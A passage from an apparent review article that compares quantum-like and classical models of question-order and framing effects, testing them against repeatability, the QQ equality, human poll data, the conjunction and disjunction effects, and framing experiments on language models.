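Asking the same question twice in a row can distinguish projection from independent error. If an agent chooses the certain option with probability 72% and its errors are independent, it gives the same answer twice with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. If the first answer is a projection, the second matches it with probability 100%. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues point out that their theory requires this repeatability, while random utility models do not.

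A high rate of repetition is weak evidence for projection, since the agent may be copying its earlier answer. A low rate is more informative, but it does not refute the theory, which covers only repeatable choices.

A harder test puts another question in between, so that the agent answers A, then B, then A again. If the two questions don't commute, answering B moves the state off the line for the agent's first answer. In two dimensions, with an angle θ between the two "yes" lines, the agent repeats its original answer with probability cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which is 62.5% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees. Tull and Ozawa show that projection guarantees the same answer to A both times only if the questions commute, and questions that commute have no order effect. So an agent that shows an order effect but always repeats its original answer to A does not fit the model.

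A classical agent can give answers that depend on question order and still repeat its first answer when asked the same question again. Tull and Ozawa describe a model by Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov in which each person starts with an answer to each question and one of three permanent habits. After answering one question, the person either keeps their answer to the other, changes it to match, or changes it to the opposite. Someone who starts with "yes" to A and "no" to B and has the matching habit will say "yes" to both if A comes first and "no" to both if B comes first. In the sequence A, B, A, the same person says "yes" three times.

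More general quantum models drop the simple projection rule and let answering change the state in other ways. These models can also combine order effects with stable answers, but without that rule they lose much of their advantage over a classical process that can change in any way.

### The law of total probability

Zwirn proposes an experiment modelled on the double-slit experiment in physics, in which detecting which slit each particle goes through destroys the interference pattern. Two identical populations play the prisoner's dilemma once against a hidden opponent. One population plays directly, while the other first answers a yes-or-no question meant to reveal whether a person is altruistic or selfish.

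Let α be the share who answer "yes", β the share of these who then cooperate, and γ the share who cooperate among those who answer "no". Cooperation in the questioned population is

αβ + (1 − α)γ

Suppose 60% say "yes" and 70% of them cooperate, while 30% of the others cooperate. The overall cooperation rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, or 54%. If people are altruistic or selfish whether or not anyone asks, the direct players contain the same 60% and 40%, and the same share of each group cooperates. By the law of total probability, 54% of the direct players should also cooperate.

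In the indeterminacy model, the direct players have not settled on either answer, so their cooperation rate also includes an interference term. In this example the term can be as large as 2√(0.42 × 0.12), or 45 points, in either direction. With real amplitudes, which Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues use, a two-dimensional model allows only the two extremes, so the direct players must cooperate about 9% or about 99% of the time. Zwirn's complex amplitudes allow anything in between. A modest difference, such as 10 points, would refute the real-amplitude version and fit the complex one, but it would be only weak evidence for the complex version, which would have fitted almost any result.

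A difference between the two populations would rule out fixed types, but a classical process that changes with each answer could still produce it. For example, the cooperation rate could be 44% at "start", 70% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no". This could happen without the question changing anyone's character, since a person who has just declared themselves altruistic may want to act consistently with that, or may have started thinking about the other player.

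Tull and Ozawa describe a real case of this kind, in which people looked at pictures of faces. When they only had to decide whether to attack or withdraw, 69% chose to attack. When they first had to say whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy", 59% attacked (7% after saying "good guy" and 52% after saying "bad guy"). The interference term can be as large as 2√(0.07 × 0.52), or 38 points, in either direction, so a two-dimensional model with complex amplitudes could have fit any direct rate from 21% to 97%. Tull and Ozawa also give a classical three-state model that fits the same data. The two-dimensional model can still be refuted, since it cannot fit another data set they mention, for wide faces.

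For a language model, the law of total probability is an especially weak test. The questioned condition adds text to the prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same average answer with and without that text. An experimenter could at least include a third condition, in which the altruism question appears in the transcript but the model does not answer it. If cooperation changes just as much in that condition, the answer did not cause the change.

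### The QQ equality

A good test of indeterminacy would be a precise prediction that holds whatever the agent's state is. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived one in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", applies to two yes-or-no questions that one group answers in the order A, B and another in the order B, A. It says that the two answers disagree equally often in both orders:

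P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

To prove this in two dimensions, let θ be the angle between the "yes" lines of the two questions. After a "yes" to A, the state lies on A's "yes" line, and the probability of a "no" to B is sin²θ. After a "no" to A, the state lies on A's "no" line. Since the "no" lines are perpendicular to the "yes" lines, the probability of a "yes" to B is again sin²θ. So the two answers differ with probability sin²θ, whatever the first answer is. The angle is the same when B comes first, so the order of the questions doesn't change this probability.

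Wang and Busemeyer illustrate the model with questions about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest, using invented numbers and an angle of 45 degrees. The probability of a "yes" is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore when the question comes first, and 50% for either when it comes second. These order effects are large, yet the two answers disagree 50% of the time in both orders.

The equality also holds in any number of dimensions. Let P be the operation that projects the state onto the part of the space for "yes" to A, and let Q do the same for B. The projections for "no" are then 1 − P and 1 − Q. Tull and Ozawa's proof works with agreement instead of disagreement. If A comes first, the probability that both answers are the same is the average, in the agent's state, of

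PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP

Multiplying out the brackets gives the right-hand side, because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it, so the probabilities of agreement and disagreement are the same in both orders. In higher dimensions the rate of disagreement can depend on the state, but still not on the order.

The equality attracted much attention when Wang and Busemeyer reported that several sets of survey data satisfied it, because it has no adjustable parameters. But its derivation assumes that answering the first question is the only thing that changes the context for the second, so it doesn't apply to a survey that gives new background information between the questions. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* describes an extension to more than two questions, or to questions with more than two answers,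 as very unlikely. Tull and Ozawa also point out that the equality by itself is a partial absence of order effects. Agents with fixed types satisfy it trivially because order makes no difference to them, so the equality is informative only when there is also an order effect.

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models do not explain this combination. A Bayesian model can produce order effects only by treating "A came first" as an additional event with its own probabilities, which redescribes the data without restricting them. A classical process that changes with each answer can also produce order effects, but generally nothing in it keeps disagreement equal, although some very simple classical processes do keep it equal.

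### A classical habit that satisfies the equality

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the clearest example. Suppose an agent answers its first question normally. On the second, it repeats its first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers as if the second question had come first.

Let the probability of a "yes" in first position be 0.7 for question A and 0.4 for question B, and let r be 0.5. If A comes first and the agent says "yes", it says "yes" to B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The probability of two "yes" answers is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The other combinations follow in the same way:

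| Order | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 27% |
| B, then A | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 27% |

Question B gets 40% "yes" answers when asked first and 49% + 6% = 55% when asked second. Question A gets 70% when asked first and 34% + 21% = 55% when asked second. Both questions show an order effect of 15 points, and the QQ equality holds exactly.

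This is not a coincidence of the numbers. If u and v are the first-position rates for A and B, the probability of disagreement is

(1 − r) [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

in both orders, because swapping u and v changes nothing. Kang's agent has no superposition or interference, only a tendency to repeat itself. Such a tendency is a natural thing to expect from a language model that has its last answer in front of it.

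The equality still rules out less balanced habits. If the agent repeats a "yes" with probability 0.6 but a "no" with probability only 0.4, disagreement is 24% when A comes first and 30% when B does. If it instead repeats either answer with probability 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the rates are about 22% and 32%. So data that satisfy the equality allow a classical explanation, but only one whose habits have the right symmetry.

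A stricter test can distinguish Kang's repetition habit from the two-dimensional indeterminacy model. In that model, the probability of switching is sin²θ after either answer and in either order, so all four switching rates must be equal. With the repetition habit, the agent switches with probability 0.30 after a "yes" to A and 0.20 after a "no". When B comes first, the rates are 0.15 and 0.35. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) sets out similar equations for models in which each answer is represented by a single line. Data that satisfy these equations also satisfy the QQ equality, but the reverse does not always hold. Anyone claiming support for the two-dimensional model should therefore also report the four switching rates. Unequal rates would not rule out a model with more dimensions, but such a model would have more adjustable parameters.

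Kang shows that if every subgroup satisfies the equality, so does the whole sample, as long as the subgroups have the same weight in both orders. But an average over many people, or over many versions of a prompt, can satisfy the equality even if none of its parts do. One subgroup's answers may disagree more often when A comes first and another's when B does, and the two violations can cancel.

A violation of the QQ equality does not rule out every quantum-like model either. In *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018) replace projections with a broader class of measurements, which can be imprecise, and find that these can violate the equality. But Tull and Ozawa show that a measurement of this class, with its standard rule for updating the state, is repeatable only if it is a projection. Using imprecise measurements to reconcile the theory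 with a failed QQ test therefore means giving up one of its basic assumptions, that an agent asked the same question twice will answer the same way.

Wang and Busemeyer expect order effects for new or unusual combinations of questions, where people have to construct an answer on the spot, but not for combinations that people know well. A classical account in which people rely on their last answer when they have no firm opinion makes the same prediction.

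### Residual contextuality

If disagreement does differ between the two orders, Kang's inequality offers a way to judge whether the difference is surprising. Let q be the difference in the disagreement rate between the orders. Let d(A) be the change in the share of "yes" answers to A when it moves from first to second position, and d(B) the same change for B. The inequality is

|q| ≤ |d(A)| + |d(B)|

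Kang derived it from a more general criterion by Janne Kujala and Ehtibar Dzhafarov. Imagine that we knew how each respondent would answer in both orders. If the share of "yes" answers to A changes by 15 points, at least 15% of respondents must answer A differently in the two orders. The same goes for B. If no more people change their answers than these shifts require, the disagreement rate can change by at most 15 + 15 = 30 points, because a respondent can go from agreement to disagreement, or back, only by changing an answer.

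If the disagreement rate changes by more than that, the order must affect more individual answers than the overall "yes" rates show. This excess is called residual contextuality. The repetition habit in the table has none, since q is zero and the shifts add up to 30 points. The two unbalanced habits, with differences of 6 and about 11 points, are also well within the limit.

In physics, contextuality often means that no classical model will work, but residual contextuality does not mean that here. A few lines of ordinary code can violate the inequality by the largest possible amount. The program answers its first question by tossing a coin. If that question was A, it gives the same answer to B, and if it was B, it gives the opposite answer to A. Each question gets 50% "yes" answers in either position, so both shifts are zero, but the two answers disagree 0% of the time when A comes first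 and 100% of the time when B does.

The indeterminacy model, by contrast, can never violate the inequality, because projection makes q zero and zero can't exceed the sum of the shifts. Clear residual contextuality would therefore be evidence against projection and for some order-dependent process. Kang measured a language model and found no confirmed case of such contextuality.

### The predictions side by side

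The table compares the models for yes-or-no questions, assuming that fixed types have definite answers and that frame-dependent utilities depend only on the current wording, plus some random error.

| Test | Fixed utilities with independent error | Frame-dependent utilities | Fixed types | State that changes with each answer | Indeterminate preference with projection | What the test can tell apart |
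|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | None | Any size | Any size | Any size | At most 50 points in two dimensions | A gap rejects independent error only; one well above 50 points also rejects two-dimensional projection |
| Same question twice in a row | Same answer only by chance | Same answer only by chance | Always the same answer | Any rate | Always the same answer | Switching rejects fixed types and projection |
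| A, then B, then A again | Same answer to A only by chance | Same answer to A only by chance | Always the same answer to A | Any rate | Answer to A can change if the questions don't commute | Constant answers together with an order effect reject projection |
| Total probability: asked directly or after another question | Equal rates | Equal rates | Equal rates | Rates can differ | Rates can differ | A difference rejects the first three models, but cannot separate the last two |
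| QQ equality | Holds, with no order effect | Holds, with no order effect | Holds, with no order effect | Holds only for balanced habits | Always holds, even with an order effect | A violation rejects projection; an order effect without a violation leaves projection and balanced habits |
| Four equal switching rates | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required in two dimensions | Unequal rates reject two-dimensional projection |
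| Residual contextuality | None | None | None | Possible | None | Its presence leaves only the classical process that changes with each answer |

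## Evidence from human surveys and experiments

Much of the support for the theory of indeterminate preferences comes from opinion polls. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans, in separate questions, whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing their ratings from the first question, but 3 points when comparing those from the second.

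### Equal disagreement in the Gallup polls

Wang and Busemeyer used this poll to test the QQ equality, which requires people's two answers to differ from each other equally often in both orders. They left out anyone who did not answer "yes" or "no" to both questions. Of the 447 people remaining in the Clinton-first group, 99 (22.1%) trusted one man but not the other, compared with 97 of 432 (22.5%) in the Gore-first group. Some of this closeness is luck, because even if the equality holds exactly, chance alone would typically separate two groups of this size by about 2 percentage points. A true difference of 5 points would also be compatible with the result.

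They ran the same test on three more Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments of their own. In the table, each arrow goes from the share of "yes" answers when a question came first to the share when it came second.

| Questions A and B | "Yes" to A | "Yes" to B | Disagreement, A first | Disagreement, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? Is Gore? | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | 22.1% | 22.5% |
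| Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Do many white people dislike black people? Do many black people dislike white people? | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? Should Joe Jackson? | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| The two hostility questions, in the laboratory | 31% → 54% | 39% → 54% | 35.3% | 27.8% |
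| Do you favour affirmative action for racial minorities? For women? (laboratory) | 53% → 59% | 70% → 64% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

In three of the four polls, disagreement hardly depends on the order, although the order effects take different forms. The gaps in the laboratory experiments are not statistically significant, but only 224 people answered each pair, so either result is consistent with a true gap of 10 points.

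The Rose and Jackson poll violates the equality by 15 points, far more than chance would explain. Before asking about each player, Gallup told respondents why he was ineligible, citing charges that Rose had gambled on baseball and that Jackson had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. The equality does not apply when respondents receive new information between the two answers, as they did here, but the data were already public when Wang and Busemeyer made this argument.

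The equality also does not determine the size or direction of an order effect. Wang and Busemeyer describe these with an index of how similar the two "yes" answers are, which for Clinton and Gore is 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. They calculate the index from the same poll that shows the shifts, so it does not predict them. With three questions, A, B and C, a two-dimensional model could make a prediction, because the indices for A and B and for B and C would determine the index for A and C.

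### Seventy national surveys

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each, along with the two laboratory experiments. They reported strong support for the equality. Researchers have since given the same survey items to a language model.

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. According to *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, 66 of the 70 surveys came from Pew. Pew paired approval of the president with satisfaction with the country in 26 surveys, and approval of Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress in 15, so two pairs of questions account for 41 of the 70. The Rose and Jackson poll is not included. The median data set has 741 people, too few to reliably detect a 5-point difference in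 disagreement, but the surveys together would probably reveal a consistent difference, especially for the pair of questions repeated 26 times.

A rival explanation is that people sometimes just repeat their first answer. Kang's version of this explanation satisfies the equality, but repetition can then only pull the "yes" rates for the two questions towards each other. In the Gallup poll on racial hostility, the rates were 42% and 46% when each question came first. Repetition would keep both rates between those values when the questions came second, but they rose to 54% and 56%. Plain repetition therefore cannot explain the surveys.

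Wang and colleagues found that several classical accounts failed, and challenged others to produce one that worked. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposed a more flexible class of repeat-choice models. Some of these predict the equality without adjustable parameters, others make it very likely, and overall they fit the data about as well as the quantum model. According to the same paper, pooling respondents as if they were all alike can lead researchers to wrongly reject some of these models. Proponents of the quantum model still emphasise that it predicts the equality without adjustable parameters. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a 2026 review, describes the equality as corroborated in attitude, perception and memory tasks. But if classical models also predict the equality, confirming it cannot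 show that opinions are indeterminate.

### Unequal switching rates

The two-dimensional model also requires all four switching rates to be equal, but in the Clinton–Gore poll they ranged from 8% to 38%. When the Clinton question came first, 8% of those who said they trusted Clinton then said they did not trust Gore, while 38% of those who said they did not trust Clinton then said they trusted Gore. When the Gore question came first, 26% of those who said they trusted Gore then said they did not trust Clinton, and 11% of those who said they did not trust Gore then said they trusted Clinton. Far more people trusted only Gore than trusted only Clinton.

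Thomas Boyer-Kassem, Sébastien Duchêne and Eric Guerci checked this prediction, which they call the Grand Reciprocity equations, in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, using all 72 data sets. They compared the four rates two at a time, which gives six comparisons per data set, and used a strict correction for multiple tests. At least one comparison failed in 65 data sets, and typically four of the six did. The other seven data sets showed no order effect, so fixed answers could explain them just as well.

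They also argue that differences between people cannot explain the model's failures, because rates that are equal for each person must be equal on average. But the survey's switching rate after a "yes" mostly reflects people who were likely to say "yes". Suppose half the population says "yes" to A with probability 90% and switches with probability 10%, while the other half says "yes" with probability 10% and switches with probability 40%. Each person fits the two-dimensional model, but the survey finds 13% switching after a "yes" and 37% after a "no". The failures therefore rule out a two-dimensional model in which everyone has the same angle between the questions. A model in which the angle can vary freely is much harder to refute, and it includes people with angles of 0 or 90 degrees, who behave exactly like people with fixed answers.

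The usual fix is to add dimensions, but Boyer-Kassem and his co-authors want a reason for each one. They also suggest a test. If a broad "yes" covers several more specific answers, researchers could ask about those answers, and the equations should hold for the most specific ones.

### The conjunction fallacy

Quantum models have also been a leading explanation of the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This violates classical probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

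In the quantum account, people evaluate the longer description by asking first whether Linda is a feminist and then whether she is a bank teller. Suppose a person's state is 60 degrees from the "bank teller" line and the "feminist" line lies halfway between them. The probability of answering "yes" to "bank teller" directly is 25%, but the probability of answering "yes" to "feminist" and then "yes" to "bank teller" is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. This can happen only if the questions don't commute, so the model must also predict an order effect. In this example, asking about feminism first would raise the share who say Linda is a bank teller from 25% to 62.5%.

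Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, asked people the two yes-or-no questions in both orders. They used Linda and three other characters, ran the study on paper and on computers, and paid some participants according to their answers. They tested for an order effect, the QQ equality and equal switching rates, and concluded that the results contradict the quantum models. The first two tests apply in any number of dimensions, so adding dimensions to a model does not avoid them. On the quantum account, people judge a description by answering the two questions in their heads, which weakens the objection that silent judgment differs from answering aloud.

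### Order effects and repeatable answers

Someone who calls Clinton honest will presumably say so again a minute later, even after a question about Gore. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that this consistency is a problem for the quantum theory, because projection cannot produce both an order effect and an answer that always stays the same when the first question is repeated after the second.

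One reply is that people are less consistent than the objection assumes. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 participants about 12 sets of issues, repeating the first question after a different one. They report that the results support the quantum prediction that answering the question in between makes the first answer uncertain again. Changed answers are evidence against fixed opinions, but people may also change an answer because the question in between reminded them of something.

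In another reply, *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) models both order effects and repeated answers using quantum instruments, a more general description of measurement from physics. An instrument specifies the probability of each possible answer and the state that follows it, which doesn't have to be a projection of the previous state.

Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*, give the example of an investor who says she feels relaxed and then answers a question about her mood. An instrument can preserve the memory of her first answer if she is modelled together with an environment that retains that answer. Busemeyer, who also co-authored the 2014 criticism and the 2017 experiment, now accepts with his co-authors that projection alone cannot account for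 both memory and order effects.

This solution weakens the evidence from the surveys, because some instruments violate the QQ equality. A modeller who uses instruments to make answers repeatable must choose one that also satisfies the equality, so the theory no longer automatically predicts the pattern found in 70 surveys.

### The disjunction effect

The disjunction effect bears more directly on preferences than polls about honesty do, because it concerns what people choose to do. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) describes two experiments by Tversky and Eldar Shafir. In one, people imagined having just played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. Most would play again if they had won, and most would if they had lost, but most declined if they did not yet know the result.

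In the other experiment, people played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different student. They defected 97% of the time when told that the opponent had defected, 84% when told that the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. If each uninformed player had guessed the opponent's move and acted as if certain of it, the defection rate would have been between 84% and 97%.

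In the quantum explanation, a player who doesn't know the opponent's move has not settled on expecting cooperation or defection, so the two expectations interfere. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* compares this to giving the opponent the benefit of the doubt. On this account, learning the opponent's move removes the interference, and players defect more often.

The explanation has the right direction but, in its standard form, not the right size. Informed players cooperated 3% of the time after a defection and 16% of the time after cooperation. Let q be the probability that an uninformed player, if asked, would expect the opponent to defect. Amplitudes add, so the uninformed cooperation rate can be at most

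(√(0.03q) + √(0.16(1 − q)))²

This is at most 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19 for any q. The lowest defection rate possible under the model is therefore 81%, slightly below both informed rates but far above the observed 63%. This limit stays the same if we add dimensions or let the state evolve before the choice, as long as the state evolves in the same way in all three conditions. To fit the data, a quantum model needs another assumption, such as that learning the opponent's move also changes how people reason about the game.

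*Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making* says that quantum models of the disjunction effect outperform their Markov counterparts, which are classical models of a changing state. But a classical model that must average the informed rates is easy to outperform. *More Causes Less Effect* notes that a classical equation with more parameters could apparently work too, and that the basic quantum version swings between "yes" and "no" indefinitely.

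Nasu and Maruyama's classical model drops the assumption that everyone is certain of the opponent's move. Suppose that 10% of uninformed players are sure that the opponent will defect, 10% are sure that the opponent will cooperate, and 80% are unsure. If the unsure players defect 56% of the time, the overall rate is

0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.63

The model fits exactly, but Nasu and Maruyama prove that it can fit any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the fit is not evidence for it. Nobody measured how often the unsure players defected, and the model does not explain why they would defect less than players who are certain either way. The model is useful because it shows that the data can be explained without interference. To test the model, researchers would have to measure how strongly each player expects the opponent to defect.

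Nasu and Maruyama also discuss an argument by Alexandros Gelastopoulos and Gaël Le Mens that these experiments never violated the law of total probability. The law concerns what the opponent did, while the experiments varied what the player was told. Uninformed players cannot react to the opponent's move, so they defect 63% of the time whether the opponent cooperated or defected, and the average is also 63%.

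### From questions to frames

None of these studies describes the same outcomes in two different ways, so none tests a framing effect. The polls measure attitudes, such as support for affirmative action, and judgements about people's honesty or hostility. The Linda problem concerns judgements of probability. People choose between actions in the disjunction experiments, but the experiments vary what people know rather than how the options are worded.

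The polls are good evidence that answering one question can change the answer to another. They are relevant to framing only if a frame acts like a first question, as in the indeterminacy account. But a person who reads "400 people will die" has not answered a question, and reading it may affect the choice in some other way. The Rose and Jackson poll is a reason for caution, because a little background information was enough to break the QQ equality, and two wordings can also convey different information.

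A more direct test would ask people both how they see the disease problem and which program they would choose. Some would answer the question about the problem first, and others the question about the programs. Everyone in a group would read the same version of the problem, gain or loss, before either question, so that the equality could be checked separately for each version.

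## Framing experiments on language models

Researchers can run a language model many times with no memory carried over between runs, so they can measure how much a change of frame shifts a single agent's choice rate. They can then compare this shift with the effects of chance and of ordinary rewording.

### The disease problem and three similar problems

Chandramouli and Gernand tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The models made 11,519 choices in total, at a temperature of 1 and without writing out any reasoning. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in a disease outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. In each scenario, the safe option saved a third of what was at risk, while the risky option saved either everything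 or nothing. The chance of saving everything was 1 in 3 for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

In the first set of scenarios, the outbreak and the fund had gain wording and the storm and the wildfire had loss wording, so a gap could have come from the topics rather than the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a second version of each scenario with the opposite wording. The table combines the two sets, so every topic appears once in each wording. Each percentage is based on 120 runs, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded rates.

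| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 70 to 85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 59 to 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 52 to 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 49 to 69 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 32 to 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 18 to 36 |

Every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored set.

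Fixed utilities with independent random error cannot produce these gaps, even if loss wording makes a model more erratic. GPT-4.1 took the safe option in all 120 gain runs, so on this view it preferred that option in every scenario, and more error could lower its rate only toward 50%, not to 38%. A single model also has no subgroups that each wording could confuse differently, as a group of people might.

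But the two wordings may not be fully equivalent. As in the original disease problem, each mentions only half of what happens under the safe option, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not include a version that gave both halves. The disease problem is also widely published, so the models may have learned the typical human answers in training.

### Frames compared with paraphrases

The simplest version of the prompt-sensitivity explanation implies that swapping gain wording for loss wording changes a model's answers about as much as any other paraphrase does.

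Results varied by 7 points across Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases in the steadiest model, which could be chance with 60 runs per wording. In another model the spread was 50 points, so we can infer very little about gain and loss wording in general from a gap measured there with one set of sentences. When Chandramouli and Gernand pooled all the versions, the gaps still ranged from 30 to 88 points, although the pooled figures partly mix wording with topic because only the original scenarios have paraphrases.

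Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared framing with paraphrasing. They took moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, and rewrote them in three ways. The first described the scenario in terms of different values, the second stressed the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other, and the third made one option more vivid. The table shows how often each model's majority answer changed, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

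| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 40% (18%) | 36% (21%) | 47% (22%) |
| Short or long term | 30% (23%) | 23% (16%) | 38% (20%) |
| More vivid | 17% (19%) | 9% (11%) | 14% (14%) |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase, while value-laden wording changed about twice as many decisions and caused larger shifts in the answer probabilities. In Llama, value-laden wording changed 31% of decisions with a shift of at least 15 points, compared with 4% for paraphrases.

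The size of the effect therefore depends on what the new words mean. This counts against the simplest form of the prompt-sensitivity explanation, but it fits a milder form in which words that favour an option make the model more likely to pick it. Many of these rewrites do not strictly test framing. For example, one changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a careful reader could take to be a different post. Hwang and colleagues also wrote the value-laden versions to favour the option the model had not chosen, which makes a change of answer more likely.

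*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used wordings whose equivalence is harder to dispute. One prompt might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and its loss-worded partner a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models read 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four different probabilities, and recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32% of the matched cases, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the answer one step towards "no", from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

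To measure noise, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models 32 scenarios in conversational language, three times each. Answers to the same wording differed in 7% of comparisons, while answers to the gain wording differed from answers to the loss wording in 34%. The framing effect was almost as large with these prompts as with the original templates. But the models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the sampling noise and also means that a tiny shift in probability can switch the answer. The share of changed recommendations therefore doesn't measure how far the underlying probabilities moved.

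Wording also changes answers to questions that do not involve preferences. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, asked nine open models factual questions, such as whether a person's story raises a consumer-law issue, in plain, negated and leading forms. Models with high average accuracy almost never answered every version of a question correctly. This is a harsh standard, because each story comes with more than 50 yes-or-no questions. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would get 54 in a row right only about 6% of the time. Still, prompt sensitivity covers errors of this kind, which a theory of indeterminate preferences does not.

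### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a problem in which everyone votes for A or B, and worded it in two ways. The first prompt told the model that it would survive if it chose A, whatever the others chose, but would die if it chose B and fewer than half of the voters did the same. The second prompt said that those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and that everyone would survive if more than half chose B.

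Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first prompt and in 68.8% with the second. The three DeepSeek models hardly changed, choosing B in 25% of runs with the first prompt and 35% with the second. Every valid answer from the 14 Claude models was A with the first prompt and B with the second, although about a quarter of their responses were refusals or otherwise unusable.

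Recognizing that the two prompts are equivalent takes some inference. The second prompt doesn't state that people who choose A are safe, so a model that doesn't infer this may treat A as risky. The second prompt is also the only one that mentions everyone surviving. Since Wang and Zhang used only one wording of each prompt, we can't tell which difference caused the shift.

The low temperature, 0.1, probably also exaggerates the shift. For a model that answers with a single letter straight away, this setting raises the odds between the two letters to the tenth power. If a model would choose B 40% of the time with one prompt and 60% with the other at a temperature of 1, it would choose B about 2% and 98% of the time at 0.1, so a difference of 20 points would become about 97. The average shift of 64.5 points is above the 50-point limit of the two-dimensional indeterminacy model, but the low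 temperature makes it weak evidence against that model. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so their gaps do not have this problem.

### The yes-no bias

Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?", but language models often give the same answer to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) looked for the cause with 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million runs of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A model might answer "no" too often because it favours the word itself or its position in the list of answers, or because it tends to reject what the question proposes.

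Huang separated the first two causes by changing both the verb and the order of the answers. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning supported a course of action 91 points less often when support meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". With "no" listed first, the difference was 49 points. Half the sum of these figures, 70 points, is the bias towards the word "no". Half their difference, 21 points, is the bias towards whichever answer came last. Some of this model's answers were impossible to decode, so the exact figures are uncertain.

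To test for the third cause, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant approval. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear preference for approving or rejecting, so its bias came from the word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the usual comparison of "approve" and "oppose", but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, a bias that reversing the question alone would not have revealed.

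The direction of the bias can also depend on grammar. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports a bias toward "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language. In 19 of these, the bias reversed when the question contained a negation.
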